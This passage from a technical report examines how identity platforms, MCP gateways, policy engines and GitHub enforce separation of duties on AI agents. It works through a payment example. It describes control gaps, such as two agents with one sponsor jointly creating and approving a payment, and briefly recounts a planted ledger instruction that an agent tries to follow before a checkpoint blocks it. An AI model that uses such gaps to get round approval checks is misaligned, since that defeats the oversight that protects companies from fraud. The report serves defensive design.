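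*EntitlementManagement.Read.All*, a November 2026 page that reproduces parts of Microsoft's API reference, shows that a package's assignment policy can apply to every agent identity in the directory. Agents and people seem to receive the same kind of assignment, which makes it more likely that Entra runs the same check on both. But none of these pages states that Entra blocks an agent from receiving an incompatible package.

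Entra's rating is therefore *enforced* for static SoD among people and *claimed* for static SoD among agents. A customer could check in an afternoon whether Entra enforces it for agents by making two test packages incompatible in both directions, giving one to a test agent and trying to give it the other. The test needs to cover all three routes, because Entra might check requests by a sponsor but not requests by the agent itself.

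### Two agents with one sponsor

Suppose the check does cover agents and the administrator has set it up in both directions. Alice sponsors two agents, A1 and A2, each with its own identity and no access yet.

| Step | Event | What the agent already holds | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice requests Payment Entry for A1 | Nothing | Pass |
| 2 | Alice requests Payment Approval for A2 | Nothing | Pass |
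| 3 | Alice requests Payment Approval for A1 | Payment Entry | Refused |
| 4 | An administrator looks for agents that hold both packages | One package each | No conflicts |

The refusal at step 3 shows that the check is working. But A1 can now create P-17 and A2 can approve it, both on Alice's instructions, and Alice needs neither package herself. The check tests E(A1) and E(A2) separately. The conflict appears only in their union, and Microsoft's description of the check includes no step that computes that union.

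The people who approve the packages might notice the conflict. Whoever approves step 2 could ask what other agents Alice sponsors, and a company could instruct approvers to always ask this. Microsoft doesn't describe a feature that shows them the answer.

Two agents can also come to share a sponsor without anybody requesting access. When a sponsor leaves the company, Entra transfers sponsorship of their agents to their manager. Suppose Alice is Bob's manager, and Bob's agent B1 holds Payment Approval. When Bob leaves, Alice becomes responsible for both A1 and B1. Neither agent's access packages have changed, so Entra has no request to check.

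A single agent could raise the same problem. Some agents have a user account as well as an agent identity, so that they can use services designed for people. According to Microsoft's overview, the account and the identity can have different access rights. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (Daily.Entra.News, 2026), on a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, reproduces advice to give both the same sponsor in most cases, so that one person can request the access each needs. If A1's identity held Payment Entry and its user account held Payment Approval, A1 could perform both steps alone. Microsoft doesn't say whether the check treats the identity and the account as one party.

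In Microsoft's Foundry, agents in the same project share one identity until somebody publishes them, and each published agent then gets its own. So a conflict check would treat all of a project's unpublished agents as a single party. After an agent is published, the check would start from the access its new identity holds.

### Whether to combine an agent's access with its sponsor's

An obvious repair is to test a sponsor and all of the sponsor's agents together. For a sponsor s, the software would compute

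E*(s) = E(s) ∪ E(a₁) ∪ … ∪ E(aₖ),

where a₁, …, aₖ are the agents that s sponsors, and apply the two-list rule to E*(s). This is the static version of Simon and Zurko's "actor", which groups all of one person's principals. At step 2, E*(Alice) would already contain Payment Entry, so the software would refuse Payment Approval for A2.

An agent's sponsor isn't always the person directing it. In its definitions of agents' owners, sponsors and managers, Microsoft advises that a published agent's sponsors usually come from the team that uses it. A finance director who sponsors 40 agents would have a conflict under almost every separation-of-duties rule, although she may never have given any of them an instruction. Administrators would probably respond by granting dozens of exceptions, or by naming junior staff as sponsors to avoid reported conflicts. It would be more accurate to test a person's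 and an agent's combined access only if the person can instruct the agent, but the software would need data identifying those people.

With Entra's existing settings, a company could instead divide its sponsors into two teams, as the makers of Nash and Poland's payment device did with bank officers. It would put every agent sponsored by the entry team into a group and make Payment Approval incompatible with that group. A2 would be in the group because Alice sponsors it, so Entra should refuse it the approval package even though A2 has never held Payment Entry. This assumes that the group check covers agents and that somebody updates the group whenever a sponsor changes. The arrangement would also prevent Alice's agents from ever approving payments.

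Custom code could make the test more precise. Daily.Entra.News reports that Microsoft has documented an extension that runs after approval and can validate a request before Entra delivers the access. At that step, a company's own program could look up the agent's sponsor, list the packages held by the sponsor's other agents and reject a bad combination. A company could build this combined check if the extension works for agents' requests, which the change log doesn't specify.

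*Beyond Human Access*, a post by Raj Behal of the consultancy KPMG on the blog of the identity vendor Saviynt, describes a version of the problem in which agents call one another. Behal writes that standard SoD rules check the permissions of one identity, so an agent that delegates work to several others can complete a restricted transaction even though none of them breaks a rule alone. The argument follows from the two-list formula, and readers can check it with the A1 and A2 example, although KPMG and Saviynt sell services together and have an interest in making existing tools look inadequate.

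### Okta's rules for users and their agents

Okta's documentation gives an example close to the payment one, in which a person can both create and pay invoices. According to Okta's *Create separation of duties rules*, read in November 2026, an administrator writes each rule for one application and fills two lists with that application's entitlements or with groups connected to it. Each list can require "any one of" its items or "all of" them. A company could therefore bar people from approvals only if they can both register a supplier and create a payment, since that combination would let someone pay an invented supplier. A rule that covers one application seems ill suited to a company that enters payments in one system and approves them in another, unless the company manages both through groups connected to the same application.

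When a user's request would break a rule, Okta can block it, allow it, or allow it with custom settings such as additional oversight. Existing conflicts are shown in *certifications*, which are reviews where someone confirms or revokes each person's access. A new rule affects only later requests and scheduled reviews, not those already under way.

Okta's *Separation of duties* acknowledges a significant gap. Okta compares a request with the entitlements the requester holds at the moment of submission. If a user who holds neither permission requests both in quick succession, each request passes:

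- E(p) ∪ {create} breaks no rule.
- E(p) ∪ {approve} breaks no rule.
- E(p) ∪ {create, approve} breaks the rule, but Okta doesn't test it.

Okta tells administrators to check the person's open requests before granting access and to run regular reviews. That is tolerable for people, who seldom request two roles in the same hour. It would work less well for agents that request access through an API, as Entra's can, because a program can easily send both requests within a second. Microsoft's page on separation of duties refers to packages that a user already has and doesn't discuss two pending requests, so Entra's customers should test that case too.

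The rules refer to "the user", and Okta doesn't describe any rule with an agent as its subject. This is less of a problem than it might seem because an agent linked to an application can act there only on behalf of a signed-in user, according to Okta's *Govern access to AI agents*, read in June 2026. The governance features control which users have access to the application.

If the application applies Alice's own permissions to what her agents do, a rule that stops Alice from holding both entitlements should also stop A1 and A2 from together creating and approving a payment, because neither agent has any access of its own. A rule written for people would therefore let Okta handle the shared-sponsor example correctly, provided Alice can't sign in under a second account. This wouldn't apply to an agent that runs overnight with its own credentials, and Okta's page doesn't cover SoD rules for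 that case.

### SailPoint's and Saviynt's checks

SailPoint is the most explicit about limiting its rules to humans. Its *Separation of Duties Overview* says the service gives visibility into the access of "human identities", and its *Managing Policies* says a violation occurs if "a human identity has access found in both lists". Both pages date from November 2026, months after SailPoint released a product for agents, so the word "human" seems deliberate.

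Each policy has two lists of up to 50 items, and a company can have 500 policies. For requests that conflict with a policy, the administrator chooses between "Block submission", which cancels them automatically, and "Allow submission", which sends them to approvers. SailPoint can also run a policy on a schedule to find people who already have conflicting access. According to SailPoint's *Handling Policy Violations*, an administrator can then mark a violation as mitigated by selecting a control that addresses it. The person keeps both permissions, and the control might be that somebody else checks their transactions every month.

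SailPoint's check before approval seems to have had the same gap as Okta's. In *SoD Policy violation not shown to approver*, a thread on SailPoint's developer forum from August 2026, a user described requesting the roles "PO Creator" and "PO Approver" together. The approver saw no warning and granted both, and SailPoint reported the violation only when the policy next ran. Another forum member replied that this was expected, because the check considers access a person already has, not access still awaiting approval. The November documentation doesn't specify whether "Block submission" compares two items in the same request.

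SailPoint offers Agentic Fabric for agents. SailPoint's *New Product* (2026) announced its general release in August with a registry of agents, human owners for each agent, access requests and access reviews. The long list of features doesn't include separation of duties. SailPoint's *Navigate 2026 product announcements* include separation-of-duties checks that prevent conflicts at the time of request, but list them under "Human Governance".

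Two parts of Agentic Fabric come close. Its graph shows who can invoke an agent and what the agent can reach, which is most of the information needed to compute a combined set like E*(Alice), but SailPoint doesn't describe applying SoD policies to the graph. In the Policy Center, administrators write rules that SailPoint says it evaluates "against each non-human identity". They might be able to write a rule about conflicting access there, but if SailPoint tests each agent separately, A1 and A2 would both pass.

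Saviynt makes broader claims. In a post about governing non-human identities, it recommends separation-of-duties analysis across applications and the same policy enforcement for people and agents, but doesn't explain how a rule would apply to an agent. In June, Saviynt (2026) announced that its software can allow, block or ask for verification of an agent's request through Google's Agent Gateway, taking into account the agent's task, the sensitivity of the data and the company's policies. The announcement includes no example of a rule on conflicting duties.

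Behal's post includes a 90-day plan for companies that lists "Extend SoD rules to agent chains" as a task for the customer between days 31 and 45. This suggests that customers should expect to do at least some of this work themselves.

| Vendor and date of reading | Whom the documented SoD rule covers | Response to a conflicting request | SoD rules for agents | Agent's access combined with owner's |
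|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra, March to July 2026 | Users | Refusal | Claimed | Silent |
| Okta, June and November 2026 | Users | Refusal, or approval with or without extra oversight | Silent | Linked agents act only for a signed-in user |
| SailPoint, August to November 2026 | Human identities | Refusal, or referral to approvers | Silent | Silent |
| Saviynt, June 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Claimed | Silent |

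### Sessions, records and access from elsewhere

Where a check at assignment does apply to an agent, its protection lasts from one chat to the next, which is a clear advantage over Amazon's temporal rules. An agent without the approval permission can't create a payment on Friday and approve it in a new chat on Monday. The check also doesn't slow down individual tool calls, and an auditor can review the whole control from a list of packages and their holders.

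Time-limited access weakens this protection a little. As with any static rule, A1 can create P-17 while it holds one package and approve the payment after switching to the other. Expiry dates could make this common, because access then changes on a schedule without anyone considering the payments still open. A careful company would wait until every payment A1 created has closed before letting it approve any.

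The software also has no record of individual payments, so it can't block A1 from approving P-17 while letting it approve P-18, or require that somebody has approved P-17 before A1 releases the money. Like the static splits on the cloud platforms, it fails all four tests.

A conflict check covers only the access that the software has on record. An administrator can add A1 to the payment creators' group directly, without any package. Microsoft warns in its workshop that such direct grants bypass approval and have no end date. Entra now has a preview of "drift" reports that compare the access identities actually have with their package assignments. According to Daily.Entra.News, Microsoft's description of the reports now covers agents as well as users. The reports classify access as "unauthorized" if it has no matching assignment and as "missing" if an assignment exists but the access doesn't.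 They can help an administrator find and remove a direct grant, but A1 may already have used it.

Keys are harder to trace. If a developer has built A1 to call the payment system with a service account's key, the payment permissions belong to that account, so A1 could use the key to create and approve P-17 even if it held only one harmless package, or none. SailPoint's Agentic Fabric searches laptops and connected systems for credentials and lists their owners, so it could help a company find the key. But SailPoint doesn't describe adding the key's permissions to the agent's own and testing the combination for conflicts.

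## Protocol specifications, gateways and open-source toolkits

Identity governance software has no record of individual payments. A gateway could keep one because it processes every tool call. How easily it can do so depends on what each call contains, which is largely determined by two standards, MCP and AuthZEN (a format for querying a policy engine).

### Tokens and scopes in MCP

MCP leaves authorization optional. For servers that use it over the web, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) prescribes a version of OAuth, the usual web standard for letting a program act on a user's behalf. In the payment example it would work like this:

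1. A1's software calls the payment system's MCP server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply shows where to get a token and can list the permissions needed, which OAuth calls *scopes*.
2. The software opens Alice's browser at an authorization server, where she agrees to the request.
3. The authorization server issues an access token that is valid only for the payment server.
4. The software attaches the token to every later request, and the payment server checks it each time.

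A scope is a short string such as `files:read`. A company could define `payments:create` and `payments:approve` and configure its authorization server never to put both in one token. This would be static separation of duties, but the specification doesn't cover how an authorization server decides what to grant.

MCP's advice to clients actually pulls the other way. If a token lacks a scope that an operation needs, the client should ask for a new token with all the scopes it requested before plus the missing one. So when A1 creates a payment and then tries to approve it, its software should request

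{payments:create} ∪ {payments:approve}.

The advice is sensible for most purposes, since it stops an agent from losing one permission each time it gains another. But an authorization server that grants whatever Alice agrees to would give A1 permission for both halves of the process.

None of this applies to MCP servers that run as local programs on the agent's machine. These servers get their credentials from their environment, so a payment tool on Alice's laptop may use a key that half the department shares. A history based on that key wouldn't show which user took each action.

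### What the July 2026 revision removed

Until July 2026, MCP had sessions. A client and server began with a handshake, and later requests could carry a session ID. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project removed both in the revision dated 2026-07-28, so that any copy of a server can handle any request without shared storage. A request to approve P-17 now looks roughly like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
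MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Authorization: Bearer <token>
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: approve_payment

{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "approve_payment",
            "arguments": {"payment_id": "P-17"}}}
```

The new, required `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers let a gateway apply a rule about `approve_payment` without reading the request body, which contains the payment number.

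The changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) also lists an optional feature that copies chosen arguments into headers. If the payment server marked `payment_id` for copying, A1's software would have to add a header such as `Mcp-Param-Payment-Id: P-17`. A gateway that evaluates only headers, as Google's access policies do, could then check the number if its rule language had a field for it. If A1 wrote P-18 in the header and P-17 in the body, a server that processes the body would have to reject the request.

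A header naming the payment's creator would not help, though. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced these headers forbids gateways and servers from trusting the header values in security-sensitive decisions, because a language model or malicious client may have influenced the arguments they come from.

In practice, MCP sessions were already a poor basis for rules about earlier calls before they were removed. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed them, explains that MCP never defined when a session begins or ends, and that clients made very different choices. The last column below shows what each choice would have meant for a rule that refuses an approval if the payment was created in the same session.

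| When the client opened a session | Clients that did this | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| For every tool call | ChatGPT, and Claude.ai until early 2026 | It never refuses anything |
| On each page load | Most web clients | Reloading the page clears the history |
| When the application starts | Most desktop clients | It works across conversations until a restart |

Almost no client resumed an old session. A gateway maker could have tested such a rule successfully on a desktop client and then found that it did nothing for ChatGPT users.

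### Finding another key

A gateway now has to choose its own key to link a creation on Monday with an approval on Tuesday. In *Governance as Infrastructure*, published by the foundation that looks after several open agent projects, Nwodo and Garg (2026) write that correlation must be "manufactured rather than inherited". They recommend using the trace IDs that the new revision standardizes, which let an operator match log entries from different services. But they warn that traces are not an audit trail, because systems usually keep only a sample of them, and only briefly. A trace also follows a single interaction, so the creation and the approval would normally have different IDs.

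Alexander's replacement for session state is the *explicit handle*. A tool that creates something returns an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument in later calls. GitHub's server already does this with the numbers of pull requests (proposed code changes), and a payment number like P-17 would work as well.

MCP does not mark handles. A handle is just a string that appears in one tool's result and another tool's arguments, so someone has to configure the gateway to treat `payment_id` in the result of `create_payment` as referring to the same thing as `payment_id` in a call to `approve_payment`. If the tool returns only a sentence, such as "Created payment P-17 for 8,000 euros", the gateway must also extract the ID from the text.

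The key must include more than the record number. Simon and Zurko's table for history-based SoD has a cell for each combination of principal, action and target, and does not use the session. The end of MCP sessions therefore affects a limit of three transfers per conversation more than the rule against self-approval, which always needed data to be kept after the conversation ended.

The principal should come from the validated token. Each request also includes a client name and version, but the client software supplies these itself ("my-app", version 1.0 in the project's example), and two agents could easily send the same ones. Nwodo and Garg point out that a single call may involve a chain of identities, as when a user asks an agent, which calls another program, which runs the tool. A gateway that stores only the last identity in the chain could not detect that A1 and A2 both work for Alice.

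The new revision also changes how a tool asks for confirmation. The server returns a question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. Because the answer comes through the software that made the request, a "yes" is weak evidence that Bob has approved Alice's payment.

### What an AuthZEN request contains

The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group standardized the exchange between a gateway and its policy engine in January 2026, so that a company can combine products from different vendors. As Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define it, a request has a subject, an action, a resource and an optional context. For A1's attempt to approve P-17, it might be:

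```
{
  "subject":  {"type": "user", "id": "alice@example.com"},
  "action":   {"name": "approve_payment"},
  "resource": {"type": "payment", "id": "P-17"},
  "context":  {"agent": "A1", "time": "2026-12-01T10:30Z"}
}
```

The reply contains a decision, true or false, and may add reasons or instructions.

The format has no field for history, and the engine's "state management" is outside the standard's scope. But the standard allows extra properties on the subject, the action and the resource. According to the standard, many engines are stateless and rely on the caller to supply every relevant attribute. A gateway could therefore send `created_by` as a property of P-17. This would be valid AuthZEN, but the name `created_by` would be agreed only between that gateway and that engine, so a company that changed engines would have to make sure the new one used the same name.

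A gateway can also send several questions in one AuthZEN message, but this doesn't check a sequence of actions because the engine treats the questions as independent. Suppose a gateway asks whether Alice may change the bank account on payment P-18 and whether she may approve P-18. If she has both permissions, the engine answers true to both questions, even if a company rule says nobody may do both to the same payment. The option to stop at the first refusal doesn't help, since neither question produces a refusal.

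Writing for the policy-engine vendor Cerbos, Baran (2026) also points out in *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy* that the standard doesn't settle how the engine gets the facts it needs. Two newer drafts from the OpenID Foundation, COAZ and AARP, partly address this gap.

COAZ describes how to turn a tool call into an AuthZEN request. In the example in the OpenID Foundation's *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, a call that looks up a customer becomes a request with the user as subject, the customer as resource, and the agent and a case number in the context. A payment engine that received both Alice's name and A1's could record the payment under Alice, as the two-agents test requires. But every value in the example comes from the token or the call, and neither includes P-17's creator.

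AARP covers prerequisites, including how software requests them, tracks them and asks for a new decision once somebody has met them. Approval by a second person seems like a natural prerequisite. If the draft becomes a standard, the check for prior approval could have a common format, but each company's policy would still have to define who counts as a second person.

### Which facts gateway rules can use

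Of the open-source gateways, agentgateway has the most detailed documentation. Its *MCP authorization* lists every MCP variable that a rule can contain. Ordinary MCP rules can test the names of the tool, the server behind it, the prompt, the resource and the method, along with anything in the caller's validated token, but they can't test a tool's arguments. Rules attached to a route through the gateway can also test the arguments and the session ID. This ability seems to be recent, or at least little known, because Jausovec (2026) wrote in August, in *7 practical MCP policies with agentgateway*, that a policy on arguments needed an external service.

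Other gateways document rules based on similar information. Envoy AI Gateway's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Gateway* describes access control based on token scopes, token claims (the individual facts in a token) and expressions in CEL, the language that Google's access policies also use. Traefik's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes rules that combine fields of the request body with token claims. WSO2 lets an administrator list the scopes and claims that a caller needs for each tool. Stacklok's *Authorization policy reference* describes how ToolHive, an open-source product, turns each claim into an attribute that Cedar rules can test. None of this documentation is dated, but all of it was online by early December 2026.

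| Gateway | Facts about the caller | Facts about the call |
|---|---|---|
| agentgateway | Token claims | Names of the tool, server, prompt, resource and method; arguments and session ID in route-level rules |
| Envoy AI Gateway | Token scopes and claims | The tool, and conditions written in CEL |
| Traefik Hub | Token claims | Method, tool name and resource address |
| WSO2 | Token scopes and claims | Name of the tool, resource, prompt or method |
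| ToolHive | Token claims | The MCP operation |

These facts are enough for a static split. In agentgateway, for example, one rule could deny `approve_payment` to A1. But according to Jausovec, a configuration with only deny rules allows everything else, including tools that the server adds later. If the payment system added an `approve_batch` tool, A1 could use it the same day. Adding a single allow rule changes the default to deny.

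A route-level rule in agentgateway could also compare the payment number with a claim in the token, so the single-payment tokens described for Amazon's Cedar rules should work here too.

### Why a counter is not a history

Some gateways keep state. An older version of Envoy AI Gateway's documentation describes a gateway session ID that encodes the IDs of the gateway's sessions with the servers behind it. The ID helps the gateway route calls but contains no record of what the caller has done.

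Rate and spending limits come closer to enforcing separation of duties, because a limit of 100 calls an hour depends on earlier calls. But they don't keep all the information that separation of duties needs. For example, if A1 and B1 have each created one payment, a gateway that counts creations for each agent records one for each, but not which payment each agent created.

| | First case | Second case |
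|---|---|---|
| Creator of P-17 | A1 | B1 |
| Creator of P-18 | B1 | A1 |
| Creations counted for A1 | 1 | 1 |
| Creations counted for B1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer when A1 asks to approve P-17 | DENY | ALLOW |

The counters are identical in the two cases, so no rule that uses only the counters and the current request can decide both correctly. Adding up euros instead of calls has the same problem if the two payments are for the same amount.

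A rate limit that counts calls narrowly enough would start to resemble a history of who did what. According to agentgateway's guide to rate limits, limits kept in an external service can use expressions that inspect the body of a call. An administrator could perhaps allow one call for each combination of person and invoice number, counting creation and approval together. Alice's agents could then create or approve invoice 4471, but the gateway would refuse a second call. This is roughly Nash and Poland's object-based rule, except that it expires when the limit's time window ends and the count restarts. It would be awkward to use, because a creation that failed for technical reasons could use up Alice's only call, and the agent couldn't try again until the window had passed.

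Agentgateway keeps the counters for its local limits in memory, so copies of the gateway don't share them and a restart resets them to zero. If the creation went through one copy and the approval through another, each would count a single call. The project advises against local limits where a company needs exact totals or long windows, and offers an external store for those cases.

### Adding a payment history to agentgateway

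A company can attach its own service to agentgateway and keep a proper record there. agentgateway's *About MCP guardrails* explains that these guardrails can inspect the full arguments of a call and its full result. The external service has two functions, according to agentgateway. `CheckRequest` runs before the call reaches the tool and `CheckResponse` runs after the tool replies, and either can refuse. Assuming that the service also receives the name of the person behind each agent, it could handle P-17 as follows:

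1. On Monday A1 calls `create_payment`. `CheckRequest` lets the call through.
2. The payment system creates the payment and returns its number. `CheckResponse` stores "P-17, created for Alice by A1".
3. On Tuesday A2 asks to approve P-17. `CheckRequest` finds that A2 also works for Alice and refuses.
4. B1 asks to approve P-17. `CheckRequest` finds a different person and lets the call through.

The service should record creations and approvals in `CheckResponse` and ignore error results. The gateway runs guardrails on a request before its own authorization rules, so a log kept by `CheckRequest` would include calls the gateway later refused.

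In Jausovec's configuration, an administrator chooses for each type of call whether the service receives the request, the response or both, and what happens if the service is down. With `failOpen`, calls go through unchecked, so an outage on Tuesday morning would allow A1 to approve its own payment. `failClosed` is the better choice here, but it leaves a small gap, because if the service fails between the first step and the second, P-17 exists with no record of its creator.

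The company can close that gap by writing its rule in HasDone form, so that nobody can approve P-17 until a person has looked into it.

IBM's open-source gateway, ContextForge, has similar hooks that run a plugin before and after each tool call. Both gateways rate *buildable* on all four tests because the customer has to write the service or plugin and keep the history.

### Cloudflare's shrinking permissions

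The network company Cloudflare has published a design in which earlier actions do change what an agent may do next. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, applies it to one run of an agent on one task. At the start of the run, the company's software fixes a ceiling on what the agent may do. A component called the Trust Ratchet then removes permissions whenever one of a list of events happens, and it never restores them during the run. If C₀ is the ceiling and R₁, …, Rₖ are the sets of permissions removed so far, the agent is left with

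Cₖ = C₀ \ (R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rₖ).

Silverlock's example is an agent that reconciles a company's accounts every night. It fetches a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team's channel. Its permission ceiling lasts ten minutes and also allows it to contact the processor's support desk. As soon as the report arrives, the ratchet removes access to both the processor and the support desk. The software that runs the agent's tools withholds the report from the model until every checkpoint has confirmed the new limits. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. When the agent tries to follow it, the checkpoint blocks the attempt because the agent no longer has access to the support desk.

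Cloudflare's model resembles Brewer and Nash's Chinese Wall, where an analyst who opens one oil company's files loses access to its competitor's. But the analyst's restriction carries over between tasks, while in Cloudflare's model a newly authorized task can have the lost permissions again.

The ratchet could stop A1 from approving P-17 within one run if the company listed creating a payment as an event that removes `approve_payment`. A1 would probably also lose the right to approve P-18. Silverlock lets a restriction narrow the records an agent can reach, but the policy has to declare each restriction in advance, when nobody yet knows the number P-17.

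On Tuesday A1 starts a new run and can approve the payment. One rule in the model might carry a restriction into that run. Protected data can enter a new task only with a classification at least as strict as it had before, and the new task then starts with correspondingly fewer permissions. But the classification belongs to the data, regardless of which agent handles it. If receiving P-17 removed A1's right to approve, it would also remove B1's, and the company wants B1 to approve the payment.

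Prior approval is an even worse fit, because the permission to release money has to be added after Bob approves, and the set of permissions can only shrink. The company could start a new task once Bob had approved, or it could keep the release inside the ceiling and hold it for a human decision, which the model permits for high-risk actions. However, Silverlock does not require the person who decides to be different from the person who started the task.

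The model's activity log would be more useful for separation of duties than its ratchet. Each entry records the person behind the task, the agent, the operation, the resource and the outcome, which is nearly everything in Simon and Zurko's table. Silverlock intends the log for investigations and for proposing changes to future permissions, and places it outside the path of live requests. A company that built the model could add a check of the log before each approval, but that would extend the design.

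Going by the paper, customers can switch on little of this. Silverlock calls the model a reference architecture. Existing OAuth standards cover narrow tokens, tokens bound to a key, and a record of who is acting for whom. An implementer would still have to provide the ratchet and the coordination between checkpoints, and the paper names no Cloudflare product that contains them. This report doesn't grade designs without a product. Silverlock also writes that access control for an agent that serves several people at once probably can't be built end to end today.

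### Microsoft's stateless kernel and its two approvals

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is an open-source set of nine packages that developers can add to an agent. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes the toolkit as it stood in April, when it was in public preview. The Agent OS package intercepts each tool call and checks it against the developer's policies. Its kernel is "stateless by design", meaning that each request carries its own context, so a company can run many copies without managing shared state.

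The sample policies, however, include a limit of 100 calls a minute and a rule that certain actions need two approvals within half an hour. For payments, the second would look like this:

```
Policy.require_approval(
    actions=["release_payment"],
    min_approvals=2,
    approval_timeout_minutes=30,
)
```

The post doesn't specify where the first approval is stored while the agent waits for the second, or where the count of calls is kept. If each copy of the kernel counted calls in its own memory, a company with three copies could allow 300 calls a minute. If the software around the agent supplied the count as part of the context, whoever controlled that software could reset the count.

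The post also leaves open whose approvals count. Suppose Alice's agent asks to release the money for P-17, and Carol is another colleague. `min_approvals=2` could have any of these meanings:

| Who approves | Any two approvals | Two different people | Two different people, neither of them the requester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, twice | ALLOW | DENY | DENY |
| Alice and Bob | ALLOW | ALLOW | DENY |
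| Bob and Carol | ALLOW | ALLOW | ALLOW |

The middle meaning is enough for the payment example because it requires two different people, so at least one must be someone other than Alice. Under the first meaning, she can approve her own payment by clicking twice, much as one caller can satisfy Amazon's `count` operator alone. A developer can find out which meaning applies before relying on the rule by reading the toolkit's public source code or by clicking twice from one test account.

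Other parts of the toolkit keep information about the past as a trust score out of 1,000 for each agent. The score falls over time unless the agent earns good marks. An agent below 400 can only read data, while one above 700 can coordinate other agents. The score doesn't help with P-17, because A1 might have an excellent score and still have created the payment it is trying to approve.

An agent's identity in the toolkit can include a human sponsor, such as Alice, which would be a good starting point for the two-agents test if the policy compares sponsors. Developers can write policies in YAML (a plain configuration format), Cedar, or Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent. Because the toolkit intercepts every call and accepts context with each one, a company could supply P-17's creator and have a rule compare the names. The toolkit therefore rates *buildable* on all four tests. A documented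 guarantee that the two approvers must be different people would raise its grade for prior approval.

### General policy engines

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a general-purpose policy engine that many companies already use for other software. Kube Agentic Networking, a project that connects agents through the server-management system Kubernetes, shows how to use OPA to check tool calls. The gateway sends the tool's name, its arguments and the caller's identity to an external service, which runs a rule written in Rego, OPA's policy language. In the project's example, the rule reads a code repository's name from the arguments and checks it against a list of two repositories.

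A rule against self-approval is hardly longer. With simplified field names, it could be:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
  input.tool == "approve_payment"
  creator := data.created_by[input.arguments.payment_id]
  creator != input.owner
}
```

`input` is the current request, and `owner` is the person behind the agent. `data` is information that the company has loaded into the engine, here a list of payments and their creators. When A1 or A2 asks to approve P-17, the owner and the creator are both Alice, so the rule doesn't allow the call. When B1 asks, the two names are Alice and Bob, so the rule allows it. A1 can still approve P-18. A similar line that looks up a payment's approver would cover the release of the money.

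If the list has no entry for P-17, the lookup returns nothing and the rule lets nobody approve P-17. A late entry is therefore fairly harmless, unlike in the `forbid` rule written for Amazon's temporal policies.

Nwodo and Garg argue that relationship-based engines suit agents better than roles do, because they check whether a particular party has the right relationship to a particular resource. OpenFGA is an open-source engine of this type. The company's software would store the relationship "Alice is the creator of P-17" when the payment is made, and the rule would let members of the approvers' team approve any payment they did not create. Because the engine keeps this history, the company does not need to build a separate database. However, the company's software must write the relationship for each payment, and if it misses the write for P-17, Alice can approve that payment. An engine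 like Cerbos can receive facts with each request, so the gateway or the application would look up the creator and include the name in the request.

All three engines are therefore rated *buildable*. The rule takes a few lines in any of them, and most of the work is keeping `created_by` complete. Copying the names from the payment system is safer than taking them from a gateway's log, because the payment system also covers payments that people enter by hand.

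## Code hosts and business applications that compare requester with approver

A payment system that stores who created P-17 can compare that name with the approver's. The company then doesn't need a gateway or a session history, and the check works the same whether A1 asks to approve the payment in the same chat or three weeks later.

The result does depend on which account name the system stores when an agent acts. The company wants to refuse an approval when

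person(approver) = person(creator),

but a simple check tests whether

account(approver) = account(creator).

Suppose A1 has created P-17 for Alice. The simple check then gives these results:

| Account that agents use | Alice approves P-17 herself | A2 approves it | B1 approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their person's | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Their own | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| One service account for all agents | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

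Only the first row is correct in every case. Separate accounts hide the link between A1 and Alice, as they do in Amazon's temporal policies. A shared account blocks Bob's agent but still lets Alice manually approve her own agent's work.

Recording everything under Alice's name prevents an investigator from distinguishing her actions from A1's. The code hosts GitHub and GitLab, where programmers store and review software, address this by recording both the agent and the person.

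### Pull requests written by GitHub's Copilot

On GitHub, colleagues review a pull request (a proposed code change), and somebody then merges it into the main version. For the four tests, opening the pull request is like creating P-17, an approving review is like approving the payment, and merging is like releasing the money. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, formerly called the coding agent, can write the change and open the pull request itself.

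If Alice asks Copilot for a pull request, she can approve it, but GitHub does not count her approval towards the number the repository requires. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, read in September 2026, states that another reviewer must approve the pull request before anyone can merge it. GitHub worded the rule more strictly in the mid-2025 preview, telling users they couldn't approve such a pull request at all. Microsoft's training page *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* also uses the stricter wording.

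Copilot is the author of each commit (a saved set of changes), and the person who assigned the task is the co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). Each commit also links to the log of the agent's session. These records reliably link the agent to a person, as a payment history would need to do. GitHub doesn't explain whether its approval rule uses the co-author's name or a separate record of the task.

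The rule has an effect only where an administrator requires approvals. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, read in August 2026, explains how to set the number of approvals required for a protected branch (a branch is a separate line of development, such as the main version). Administrators can also let chosen users, teams or apps bypass the rules, so an auditor should check whether any agents are among them.

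GitHub's rules may let reviewers approve changes they asked Copilot to make. Suppose Bob is reviewing Alice's pull request, asks Copilot in a comment to rewrite part of it, and then approves the result. GitHub's rule excludes the person who asked for the pull request, but the documentation on reviewing Copilot's work doesn't cover someone who asked for a later change. An optional rule requires approval from someone other than the last person to push, or upload, a change. It would exclude Bob if he had pushed the rewrite himself, but perhaps not if Copilot pushed it for him.

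### Copilot as the approver

Copilot can also review code, and since September 2026 administrators have been able to let its approvals count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and new commits cancel Copilot's approval just as they cancel a person's. A few days before the launch, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's full automatic review to pull requests that its own cloud agent opened.

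This raises the possibility that Copilot writes a change for Alice and then approves it. In its September guide to code review, GitHub doesn't specify whether such an approval counts. If it does, the number of required approvals matters a great deal:

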